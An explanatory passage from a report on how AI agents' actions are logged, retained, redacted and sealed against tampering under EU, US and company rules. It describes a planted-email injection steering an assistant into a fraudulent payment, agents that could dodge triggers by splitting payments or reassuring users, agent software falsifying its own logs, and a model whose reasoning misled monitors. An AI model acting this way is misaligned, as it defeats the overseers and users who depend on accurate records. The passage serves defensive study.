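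Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the EU did delay the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which incidents a provider would have to report, so the duty probably won't have much practical effect before December 2027.

Even then, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without the required logs, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

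The exemption suits machines that stay the same for years better than it suits agents. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, change its instructions or connect it to new tools. A new model could well count as a significant change, though the text doesn't give a test for this.

### How much detail is enough?

Article 12 describes what logs are for, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. Those logs must include at least:

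- when each use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who checked the result.

The only content on this list is the input that produced a match. If the software checked 10,000 faces and matched three, the minimum would cover three images. A match determines which content has to be kept, much as the trigger does in a car's event data recorder.

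Nothing similar exists for a hiring agent. A record of its tool calls would show that it opened an application and gave it a low score, but not that it misread a year of medical leave as unemployment. To find that error, a reviewer would need the application, or at least a reference to an original that the employer still has. Article 12 therefore probably requires access to some content when an agent's mistakes depend on what it reads. It doesn't clearly require the employer to store a second copy, and it doesn't mention reasoning traces.

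*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from poor human oversight or confusion about who was responsible, and a record of the system alone may not reveal them. This is a good reason to record who approved a decision and what they could see. It is less certain that the law requires such records, because legislators required the names of human checkers only for biometric systems. The records would also reveal more about the employees who check the agent's work. Employers must at least tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

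Changes in the agent are easier to record without much personal data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it can be hard to distinguish behaviour a provider expected from a substantial modification. An agent that saves lessons from each task may act differently after six months, even if nobody has released a new version. Article 12 expressly covers events that may lead to a substantial modification. Version numbers and a history of changes to the agent's memory would help identify these events, and the history can refer to a memory without repeating its contents.

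Technical standards might eventually settle some of this. ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, covers common capabilities and an information model for recording events. A draft reached the voting stage in 2025. Nobody has to follow the standard unless a law or contract adopts it, and following even the finished version would not automatically satisfy Article 12. Companies are legally presumed to comply if they follow a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal or common specifications adopted by the Commission. The Omnibus cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

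For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system that uses an outside company's model. The system's builder is responsible for complying with the Act, but it may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. It can log what it sent to the model and what came back, but not a filter or an unannounced update on the developer's servers. Article 19 doesn't require it to keep records it doesn't control.

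### Duties outside the AI Act's high-risk rules

Laws aimed at the most powerful models require less logging than their emphasis on safety might suggest. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for models. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of such models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

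Older kinds of regulation are more demanding. California's employment regulations require employers to preserve the data that automated systems use or produce in decisions about applicants and staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep their business communications.

| Rule | What must be kept | Metadata or content? | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Metadata, with the amount of content left open | Six months |
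| EU code of practice | Documentation of serious incidents | Neither for ordinary sessions | Five years |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of safety documents that a developer publishes with redactions | Neither | Five years |
| California employment regulations | Data used in or produced by automated employment decisions | Both | Four years |
| US rule for brokers | Business communications sent and received | Content | Three years |

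A developer could follow SB 53 without keeping any user transcripts, although it would then struggle to explain an incident. The rules that require companies to keep content apply only to particular decisions or relationships. For example, if a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the broker must keep the email. The agent's reasoning before it wrote the email is not obviously a business communication, and the rule was not written with reasoning traces in mind.

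These periods can differ widely for the same event. From late 2027, a company that uses one agent to screen applicants in Paris and Los Angeles would have to keep the Paris logs for at least six months. It already has to keep the Los Angeles data for four years. The longer period can help a rejected applicant prove discrimination, but it also preserves the applications of thousands of people who never complain.

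### What developers keep

For everyone else, the developer sets the retention period in its terms. The table shows the periods that three companies had published by late 2025. They change these terms fairly often, so users should check the current version.

| Developer | Consumer chats | Business use through its programming interface (API) | What can last longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for logs used to detect abuse | Data needed for legal or security reasons |
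| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Five years if a consumer allows training; two years for text flagged as breaking its rules, and seven for the automated scores |
| Google | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | 55 days for logs used to detect abuse | Up to three years for consumer chats that human reviewers have seen |

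Consumers usually leave the longest record, partly because they want to go back to old conversations. If Dana never deletes anything, OpenAI or Anthropic keeps her history indefinitely. When a business sends the same request through the API, the developer normally deletes its copy within weeks, unless the business uses a feature that stores conversations or files for longer.

Agents can create more revealing records than chatbots do. When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, its terms allowed the company to keep deleted conversations and screenshots for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots could also include information unrelated to the task, such as a list of other appointments on the same page.

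Anthropic deletes most conversations but keeps flagged ones longer for investigation, somewhat as a car recorder saves data when triggered. But the trigger is a user who appears to have broken the company's rules. If a planted email tricks Dana's assistant into paying a fraudster, Dana has broken no rule, and the filter may not flag the conversation. The log that could explain the theft would then be deleted on the ordinary schedule. To investigate agents' failures, a company would also need other triggers, such as a disputed payment or a user's complaint.

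### What does "zero" mean in zero data retention?

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer doesn't store a business customer's inputs and outputs by default. OpenAI excludes the content of customers it has approved for this arrangement from its abuse-monitoring logs. Some features can't work this way because they must store data, such as a file that an agent will use again later. Anthropic also offers the arrangement to approved business customers, but can keep flagged sessions for up to two years. Both companies make exceptions to meet legal obligations.

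A zero-retention contract covers only the developer's copy. A clinic could have one with Anthropic while its own software saved every prompt, and the tools its agent used would keep their own records. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to keep their own logs under Article 26(6), even if the model's developer retains nothing. This division seems reasonable, because the hospital or employer that chose to use the agent keeps the log and the developer doesn't hold a second set of logs covering all its customers. But the developer may then be unable to see that the same fault has harmed people at ten different companies.

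Logs kept for six months are of little use to an investigator if nobody can find them, and many deployers aren't ready to do their part. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The gap between an agent and its tools

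Even two well-kept logs can be hard to connect. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Before MCP, each AI vendor built its own incompatible connections. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, compares MCP to a USB-C port.

A July 2026 release lets a company use the service that manages its employees' logins to centrally control which agents may connect to which systems. Duraphe considers this a real improvement, but MCP still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what agents do once connected. The access settings would show that Dana's assistant was allowed to use a booking tool, but not which appointment it cancelled there.

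MCP lets a tool send log messages to the agent's software. Its 2025 specification describes their format and forbids including passwords or information that identifies a person. The tool's operator decides which messages to send, and neither side has to keep them. The messages are useful for finding bugs, but an investigator can't rely on them as a record.

Suppose the assistant cancels another patient's appointment at 10:04. The assistant's log identifies the call by its own number, and the clinic's log shows a cancellation by an outside agent. If forty people's assistants contacted the clinic that minute, the times alone won't show which one cancelled the appointment. A standard could require both sides to record the same call number, along with the time, the tool's version, the result and whose authority the agent used.

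All of this is metadata, so logging it would be one of the simplest ways to make incidents easier to investigate without storing Dana's emails. If Dana kept the same number across errands, companies could combine their records of her. Using a new random number for each errand would avoid most of that risk.

### When a duty to keep meets a duty to delete

Once the high-risk rules apply, companies will have to reconcile a six-month minimum retention period with data protection law, which requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. The Omnibus confirms that, with a few exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The six-month rule also allows for different requirements under data protection law, but the GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, so a company can't simply look up which duty takes precedence.

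Articles 19 and 26 cover the logs that a system generates automatically, so a company that puts every email and web page in those logs may have to keep them all for at least six months. If Dana's assistant were high-risk, deleting the text of her emails after 30 days could breach that minimum. A provider could log a reference to each email for six months and store the text separately for a shorter time. It would have to show that the references are enough for the purposes in Article 12, and no court has tested that argument.

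The same problem arises when someone asks a company to erase her data. Under the GDPR, the company can refuse if EU law requires it to keep the data. That is a strong defence for keeping a record of when the agent acted and which version was running. It is much weaker for keeping the full text of a sister's email, because Article 12 of the AI Act is vague enough to let a company log the text but doesn't clearly require it.

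Health data are even more difficult. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this exception to other providers and to deployers. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The exception doesn't cover logs kept in case an agent makes a mistake, so a company couldn't rely on it to keep a record of the sister's seizures for an investigation. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

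Regulators can also interrupt deletion. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, to order a company to retain data needed to check whether it has complied. This power covers most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as Google did for Gemini. Like a legal hold, such an order could override a short deletion period. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, which gives users more protection than an open-ended order would.

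The Act resolves one such conflict itself. When police use software to look for a suspect's face in recorded footage, they need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, in most cases no later than 48 hours after they start. The log must include the image that led to a match and must normally be kept for at least six months. But if authorisation is refused, Article 26 requires the police to stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The police file must still show that the search took place.

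## Can an agent recorder keep only what surrounds an incident?

A car's event data recorder largely avoids the conflict between keeping and deleting data, because it overwrites almost everything and saves only the seconds around a crash. Companies could build something similar for agents, and it would work well for failures that people notice quickly. But harm from an agent can take months to surface, and a buffer long enough to cover that delay would itself be a large store of private data.

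### How an agent recorder would work

Engineers have already built a recorder of this kind for ordinary software. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes Hindsight, a tool for finding rare faults in systems that run on many machines. The paper compares it to a dash-cam that saves its footage after a jolt. Each machine writes a detailed record of every request to its own memory, and sends the record to a central store only if a trigger fires, such as an error or an unusually slow reply. Every request also leaves "breadcrumbs" that show which machines handled it, so a trigger on one machine can make the others send their records of that request too.

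For an assistant like Dana's, the recorder could work as follows.

1. **Buffer.** The runtime writes each session's full content to a temporary store, which deletes it after a fixed number of days.
2. **Metadata.** The runtime writes times, tool names, call numbers and model versions to a separate log and keeps them longer, perhaps for six months.
3. **Trigger.** The recorder reacts if the agent attempts a blocked action, a payment exceeds a limit, a user complains, or a classifier (a program that sorts sessions into harmless and suspicious) raises an alarm.
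4. **Save.** The recorder copies the session to a protected store. It also asks the operators of the agent's tools to keep their records of the same calls, much as Hindsight follows its breadcrumbs.
5. **Review.** If a reviewer finds nothing wrong, the company deletes the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the copy until the investigation ends.

The review matters because false alarms would add up. If a classifier wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, a service with a million sessions a day would keep records of 1,000 harmless sessions daily, or 365,000 a year.

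It is also unclear how much the recorder should save around a trigger. NHTSA could measure how long drivers take to cross an intersection, but Pustozerova and colleagues regard the equivalent for agents as an open research question. Saving the whole session is a sensible starting point, since the cause could be in the first email or the last tool call. A recording of one session would still miss a false memory planted months earlier.

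### Would a trigger have caught the theft from Dana?

Suppose again that a planted instruction made Dana's assistant send $80 to a fraudster. The agent attempted nothing that its rules blocked, and the payment would not have triggered a $100 limit. A classifier might have recognised the instruction. Otherwise, the log would survive only if Dana noticed the theft and complained before the buffer expired.

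The buffer at least includes successful actions, which an error-only log would miss. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists recording only errors as a common mistake, because nobody can then reconstruct the full sequence. Such a log would have been empty in Dana's case, because there were no errors.

There is some evidence that classifiers can recognise serious incidents. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the security-test incidents it disclosed in July 2026, and that the classifiers that screen Claude Code's automatic actions would have blocked two. However, these incidents were already known, and a cyberattack looks more unusual than a small payment to the wrong clinic.

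### Where the comparison with a car fails

A crash is detectable within milliseconds. Hindsight also depends on symptoms appearing soon after their cause, and Zhang and colleagues think a buffer of tens of seconds is enough. Incidents involving agents can take far longer to discover. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites reports that OpenAI needed about a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own testing. Willison (2026) notes that the earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. In August, the company found another from January.

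A buffer long enough to cover such delays protects people's privacy much less than a car's does. The car's buffer holds a few seconds of one person's driving, which is overwritten before anyone could ask for it. A 30-day buffer for agents would hold a month of every user's tasks, including the emails their assistants opened. Someone could steal that data, or a court could order the company to stop deleting it, as one did with OpenAI.

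The car also records a fixed list of numbers. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because the fact that explains a failure may be one sentence in an email. An agent's records are therefore large, and their size varies widely. Yu, Gui and colleagues measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes in *The Hidden Footprint* (2026). The median task left 715 kilobytes on disk, and one task in ten left 81 megabytes or more, while NHTSA's longer crash record adds about 1.33 kilobytes per event.

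Much of that volume is repetition. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent checked a 2-kilobyte file 200 times and produced 323 megabytes of records, because the software saved the whole history at every step. Storing each piece once made records 5 to 33 times smaller, and the researchers could still reconstruct the conversations. A buffer would then need less storage, but one copy of the sister's email reveals as much as twelve.

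The most troubling difference is that the agent can influence whether the trigger fires. A driver can't stop a crash sensor from registering an impact, but an agent could avoid the trigger by splitting a $150 payment in two to stay under a $100 limit, or by telling Dana that everything had gone well, so that she had no reason to complain.

Anthropic found a real example of this problem when it tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The model's reasoning emphatically described the environment as simulated, and the monitors treated that as true. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that agents may alter logs, and that attackers who know the reporting rules could design attacks to evade them. Signals from outside the agent are harder to manipulate.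 For example, a bank could report a disputed payment, or the clinic could report that it had no booking for Dana.

An attacker might also set off a trigger on purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack meant only to make a company disclose confidential information in its incident report. A trigger should therefore make the recorder save the log without automatically showing it to anyone.

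### How many days should the buffer cover?

A simple model can show the trade-off, though its inputs are illustrative guesses. Suppose that people discover half of all incidents within 10 days, half of the remainder in the next 10 days, and so on. Statisticians call this an exponential delay. If every discovery leads the company to save the log, a buffer of *T* days preserves this share of incidents:

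**share preserved = 1 − 2^(−T/10)**

After 30 days, for example, 12.5% of incidents are still undiscovered, so the company has lost the content for those and preserved it for the other 87.5%. The last column assumes a million sessions a day.

| Buffer | Incidents preserved | Sessions held at any time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 50% | 10 million |
| 30 days | 87.5% | 30 million |
| 60 days | 98.4% | 60 million |
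| 90 days | 99.8% | 90 million |

Extending the buffer from 30 days to 90 preserves another 12.3% of incidents but means holding 60 million more sessions. The last 30 days of that extension account for half of the extra sessions but add only 1.4 percentage points. If one session in 100,000 causes an incident, the service has 10 incidents a day, and the full extension preserves the evidence for about one more of them each day. That could justify holding so much more private data if the incidents are serious, but it is harder to justify for minor errors such as wrong restaurant bookings.

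The model also assumes that staff save the log whenever somebody reports harm. If they treat one complaint in ten as an ordinary refund request and let the log expire, no buffer can preserve more than 90% of incidents.

### What if discoveries come late?

The exponential delay is probably too optimistic, because some kinds of harm stay hidden much longer than others. Computer break-ins are a rough guide. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident investigators, gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who got IT jobs under cover. Intrusions with the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, so companies that kept logs for 90 days could not find out how the attackers got in.

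The table below adds a slow group to the model, made up of one in five incidents. Half of these take more than 122 days to discover. The last two rows also assume that automatic triggers, such as classifiers, immediately save the records of 60% of all incidents.

| Assumption | Preserved with 30 days | Preserved with 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slow incidents | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| One in five is slow | 73% | 88% |
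| One in five is slow; triggers catch slow and fast incidents equally well | 89% | 95% |
| One in five is slow; triggers catch only fast incidents | 81% | 88% |

A longer buffer is a poor way to handle incidents that are discovered late. With the slow group and no automatic triggers, the company would need to keep every session for more than 800 days to get back to 99.8%, and it would then hold over 800 million sessions.

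Good triggers help much more, but only if they catch incidents that people would otherwise discover late. In the last row, the triggers add almost nothing at 90 days, because by then people have found nearly all the fast incidents. This may be the most realistic case, since users may also miss an attack that gets past a classifier. A company should therefore judge a trigger by the slow incidents it catches rather than by its overall success rate.

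Mandiant's figures do not show that companies should keep agents' content for years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days, but this advice concerns records from network devices and the systems that run virtual machines. For agents, the closest equivalent is metadata. Mandiant's cases also come from organisations under targeted attack, so the delays may differ from those in a case where someone's assistant paid the wrong clinic.

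### What data would replace the guesses?

For each incident, a company would need to record when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, which trigger fired (if any) and when staff saved the log. It should separate these records by type of harm, because some harms take longer to notice than others. A wrong payment appears on a bank statement within weeks, but someone whose private email leaked may never find out.

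If the company deletes content after 30 days, it will confirm few incidents that surface later, because the evidence will be gone. Its own figures could then easily mislead it into thinking that 30 days is enough.

Complaints that arrive after the content has expired would help correct this bias, since the metadata can still show when the session happened. A company could also plant harmless fake incidents in test accounts and count how many its triggers catch. There seem to be no published figures of this kind for consumer agents.

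### Can redaction make the buffer safer?

A company could also remove personal details before it writes an entry to the log. AWS recommends this because personal data in the log creates a risk each time somebody uses it. The simplest tools search for fixed patterns. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains that these patterns work well for email addresses and phone numbers but can't match names that weren't specified in advance.

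The same limit applies to passwords and access keys. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a scanner left a planted secret in place in all 10 runs because the secret matched none of the 14 formats the scanner could detect. It caught all 5,000 random keys tested for each of those formats.

Tools that use language models are better at finding names, but results vary widely. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested four tools on 1,067 real police reports and counted a report as a failure if the tool missed even one name.

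| Tool | Reports with at least one missed name |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, built for police reports | 2.1% |

Walia and colleagues developed bc2 themselves and improved it using the same reports, so 2.1% may be too low. Before those improvements, it failed on 11.1%. Even so, bc2 uses GPT-4.1, an older model than GABRIEL's, which suggests that adapting a tool to its documents matters at least as much as using a newer model. An assistant's log is harder to adapt to than a police report because the log can contain almost any kind of document.

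Dana's log also contains information more sensitive than names. *REDACT* (2026) tested how much of the most sensitive personal information different tools could find. Presidio found 7%, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, so even the best of these missed almost a quarter. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports no leaks in a test of its own tool on 1,124 queries. The police reports are a better guide to how a general tool performs on documents its makers did not choose.

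Redaction can also remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a company had cleaned with Presidio. The tool had missed 159 names, yet more than 90% of the items it removed as phone numbers were not personal data. In Dana's log, a similar mistake could remove the evidence an investigator most needs, the fraudster's account number in the planted email.

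In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure together. They ran 240 simulated tasks on customer records, most with a deliberate fault, such as an agent fetching the wrong customer's data. They then checked whether a program could use the redacted log to repair the fault, and whether an attacker could use it to identify the customer from a list of 32 candidates.

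With pattern-based redaction, the attacker still identified the customer in 225 of the 240 tasks, often from encoded identifiers that the patterns had missed. The program repaired only 120 of 190 faulty results using the redacted log, compared with all 190 using the original log.

Two alternatives preserved every repair and defeated that attack. One replaced each identity with a code that stayed the same throughout a task. The other recorded only the result of a comparison, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". In Dana's case, the log could record that the account the assistant paid did not belong to the clinic it booked. With codes, an investigator could also see that the account first appeared in one of the emails, without reading her sister's name.

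Neither method protects customers completely. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify 97 of the 240 from the row counts alone, until Xu and colleagues removed those counts from the version with comparisons. A second repair program, tested on other tasks, fixed all 42 faults using codes but 39 using comparisons. The researchers also knew what kinds of fault to expect. A company can't record the right comparison for a failure that nobody has imagined, so these methods suit the longer-lived log better than the short buffer.

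### Sampling and longer periods for risky tools

Sampling reduces the number of people in the log instead of the detail about each one. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) distinguishes head-based sampling, which selects requests when they start, from tail-based sampling, which selects them after they finish. Zhang and colleagues point out that a widely used tracing tool samples 0.1% of requests at the start by default, so it captures only about one rare failure in a thousand. Tail-based sampling can favour sessions that look unusual, but the selection still happens long before Dana arrives at the clinic on the wrong day.

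Some designs keep every record for a short period and a sample permanently. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) proposes keeping all records of an agent's decisions, each under a kilobyte, for 30 days and 1% of them indefinitely. Full sessions record people's errands, so a sample of them needs an end date too. Under the same rule, a company handling a million sessions a day would add 3.65 million of them to a permanent archive every year.

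Longer retention periods for risky tools are a better use of the extra storage. Suppose 5% of sessions involve a payment and these cause half of all incidents. If the company kept them for 90 days and everything else for 30, it would hold 33 million sessions and, in the simple model without slow incidents, preserve 93.7% of incidents. It would get half the benefit of a 90-day buffer for every session while storing 3 million extra sessions instead of 60 million. It would have to keep what the agent read as well as the payment itself.

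AWS recommends keeping logs for different periods depending on their purpose: 7–14 days for debugging, 30–90 days for operations and one to seven years for legal compliance. These tiers are useful only if the company also separates the logs' contents by purpose. If it files Dana's whole transcript under compliance because one entry records a payment, her sister's email could stay there for seven years.

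### Recording only changes of control

The recorder for automated driving makes an entry when the car or the driver takes over, and otherwise records almost nothing. An agent's equivalent would record when Dana gave an instruction, when the assistant asked for permission, what she approved, and when the assistant handed work to another agent. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, comes close to this. It requires the log to include a permission decision for every attempted tool call, and a start and an end for every call that goes ahead.

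Such a log could show whether Dana approved the payee, if it included the request she saw on her screen. It could not show why the assistant chose that payee, so it would work better as a long-term record alongside a short buffer than as a replacement for one.

The choice of fields still needs care. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes logging each action the agent wanted to take, the rule that allowed or blocked it, any human approval, and what happened next. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, but includes what each tool returns. For Dana's email search, that would be all three emails. The company would have to store message numbers instead of the emails to keep her sister's seizures out of the log.

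## How can a log be locked against misuse and still be checked?

If a company keeps a log for six months, someone could misuse it at any point in that time. An employee could change the entry showing that the assistant paid the wrong account, or read Dana's emails out of curiosity. The company could keep a readable copy after promising to delete it. Engineers have tools to guard against all of this, most of them much older than AI agents, but each leaves a gap that somebody could exploit.

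### Chaining the entries together

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows how to find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

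A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, so the example below uses a toy rule. Each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. In the last column, somebody has changed Dana's payment from $80 to $30.

| Entry | Number in it | Hash | Hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
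| Booking number | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Payment in dollars | 80 | 964 | 914 |
| Receipt number | 305 | 053 | 703 |
| Words in the reply to Dana | 96 | 467 | 017 |

The payment's original hash comes from 412 × 7 + 80 = 2,964. With $30 the sum is 2,914, and every later hash changes as well. If the culprit edits only the payment, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch there. Replacing 964 with 914 just moves the mismatch to the receipt. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a false receipt number of 655 would bring the third hash back to 053. With SHA-256, that kind of repair isn't feasible.)

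However, the culprit can also recalculate every hash to the end. The forged chain, which ends in 017, is then consistent, and only someone who had already written down 467 could tell that it was false, so someone outside the company has to hold the newest hash. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even when a log allows additions but no edits, people still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

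*Agent Flight Recorder* measures how much protection each layer adds by altering a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Type of tampering | Chain alone | Chain and group hashes | With an outside copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
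| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not reveal changes to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. The second layer combines the hashes of 100 entries, pair by pair, until one hash represents the whole group. The company can prove that an entry belongs to the group by revealing about seven other hashes but none of the other 99 entries. Neither layer helps if the company keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is internally consistent. To prevent that, the system posts each group's hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

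The full system adds little time or storage per entry. It typically took 48 millionths of a second, and storage rose from 272 bytes to 512. Posting the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network, but $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If an agent makes one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of its recent activity would have no outside copy. Nobody can trust entries that an attacker writes after taking over the machine.

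A blockchain is often unnecessary. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if both sides agree on one in advance. Such a service would probably be enough for a dispute between Dana and the company that supplies her assistant.

### False entries from the start

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

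Reading the log more carefully is not a reliable way to detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of them as altered and a panel of people recognised 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine records.

A second record, kept by a separate program that the agent's software could not write to, worked much better. The program logged every message to and from the model and every process the agent started. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, for which the researchers fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted.

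These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that works in a browser for an hour. The second record is also a privacy problem. It had to hold slightly more data than the log it was used to check, and the researchers' stored version took up 2.78 times as much space. For Dana's errand, it would contain at least one more full copy of her sister's email.

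A smaller second record can still check the most consequential actions. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine a firm whose mail server records the recipient of each email and a hash of each attachment. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the server delivered four. The firm can discover that the fourth email needs explaining without keeping a second copy of the text. They also prove, under simple assumptions, that no seal on an agent's own log can prove that the log is complete.

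The clinic and the card network already keep records that do this for part of Dana's errand. If the assistant's software left the planted email out of the log, though, those records would show a payment to a fraudster but not why it happened.

### Keeping a hash in place of the content

A hash can identify an email whose text the company has deleted, because anyone can hash the copy in Dana's mailbox and compare the two hashes. Someone who steals the log can't turn the hash of a long, unpredictable message back into text.

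Short values are different, because a thief can try them all. A single graphics card can make a billion guesses a second, so it can try all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. Dana's birth date is even easier to guess, since a century has only about 36,500 days.

The company can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash calculation. A thief without the key can't test guesses, but an employee with both the key and the log still can, and so can anyone who forces the company to hand over both. The company should therefore store the key separately from the log, and must keep it for as long as anyone may need to check the hashes.

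Keyed hashes can also show who gave an instruction. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. The user's device signs each message with a key that the agent never sees, and the gateway records every decision in a hash chain. A planted email written in Dana's name would lack her signature. In a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven harmful tool calls that the tested agents attempted, along with one legitimate payment to a new payee. Each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds. The harm to honest users could be larger than one blocked payment suggests, because users like Dana want their assistants to pay new payees, such as a clinic.

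### Splitting a key between three parties

If investigators may need the text itself, the company has to keep it but can encrypt it. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each entry its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and cannot work out the others. But the system calculates all the keys from one master secret, and anyone who obtains the key for a group of entries, for example through a subpoena, can read every entry in that group. The design limits disclosure only when the parties cooperate, according to the paper itself.

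A company can make forced disclosure harder by splitting a key so that no single party has all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and its simplest version uses only a straight line.

Suppose the key to Dana's log is 42. The program picks a slope at random, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 5*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 42. It gives each party one point on the line and then deletes the key.

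| Party | Point |
| --- | --- |
| Deployer | (1, 47) |
| Dana's representative | (2, 52) |
| Outside investigator | (3, 57) |

If the deployer and the investigator agree to open the log, they can combine their points and calculate that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. One step back from 47 gives 42. Any other pair of points gives the same answer. One point alone is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the answer.

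With this arrangement, one bribed employee or one court order against the deployer is not enough to open old logs. But a court could order two of the parties to cooperate, or two of them could collude, so the choice of keyholders matters at least as much as the mathematics. Two keyholders who combine their points also learn the whole key and could keep a copy, so splitting a separate key for each session is much safer than splitting one master secret.

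Splitting the keys also doesn't protect the text before it is encrypted. The runtime has to handle Dana's emails in readable form, so an attacker who controls it can copy them without any keyholder's approval. And if an engineer needs a second party's approval to investigate every minor fault, the company will be tempted to keep an unencrypted copy. It could reduce that temptation by leaving the metadata readable and splitting only the keys to the content.

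### Deletion by destroying the key

A chain is supposed to be permanent, which conflicts with a promise to delete records. If the company removed the $80 payment from the toy chain, the receipt's hash would come out as 189 instead of 053, and an honest deletion would look like tampering.

The company can get around this by calculating the chain from hashes or encrypted text rather than readable text, and later destroying the key. The entry stays in place and the chain still passes the check, but nobody can read the entry. Kodathala also erases the encrypted contents but leaves the row in the log.

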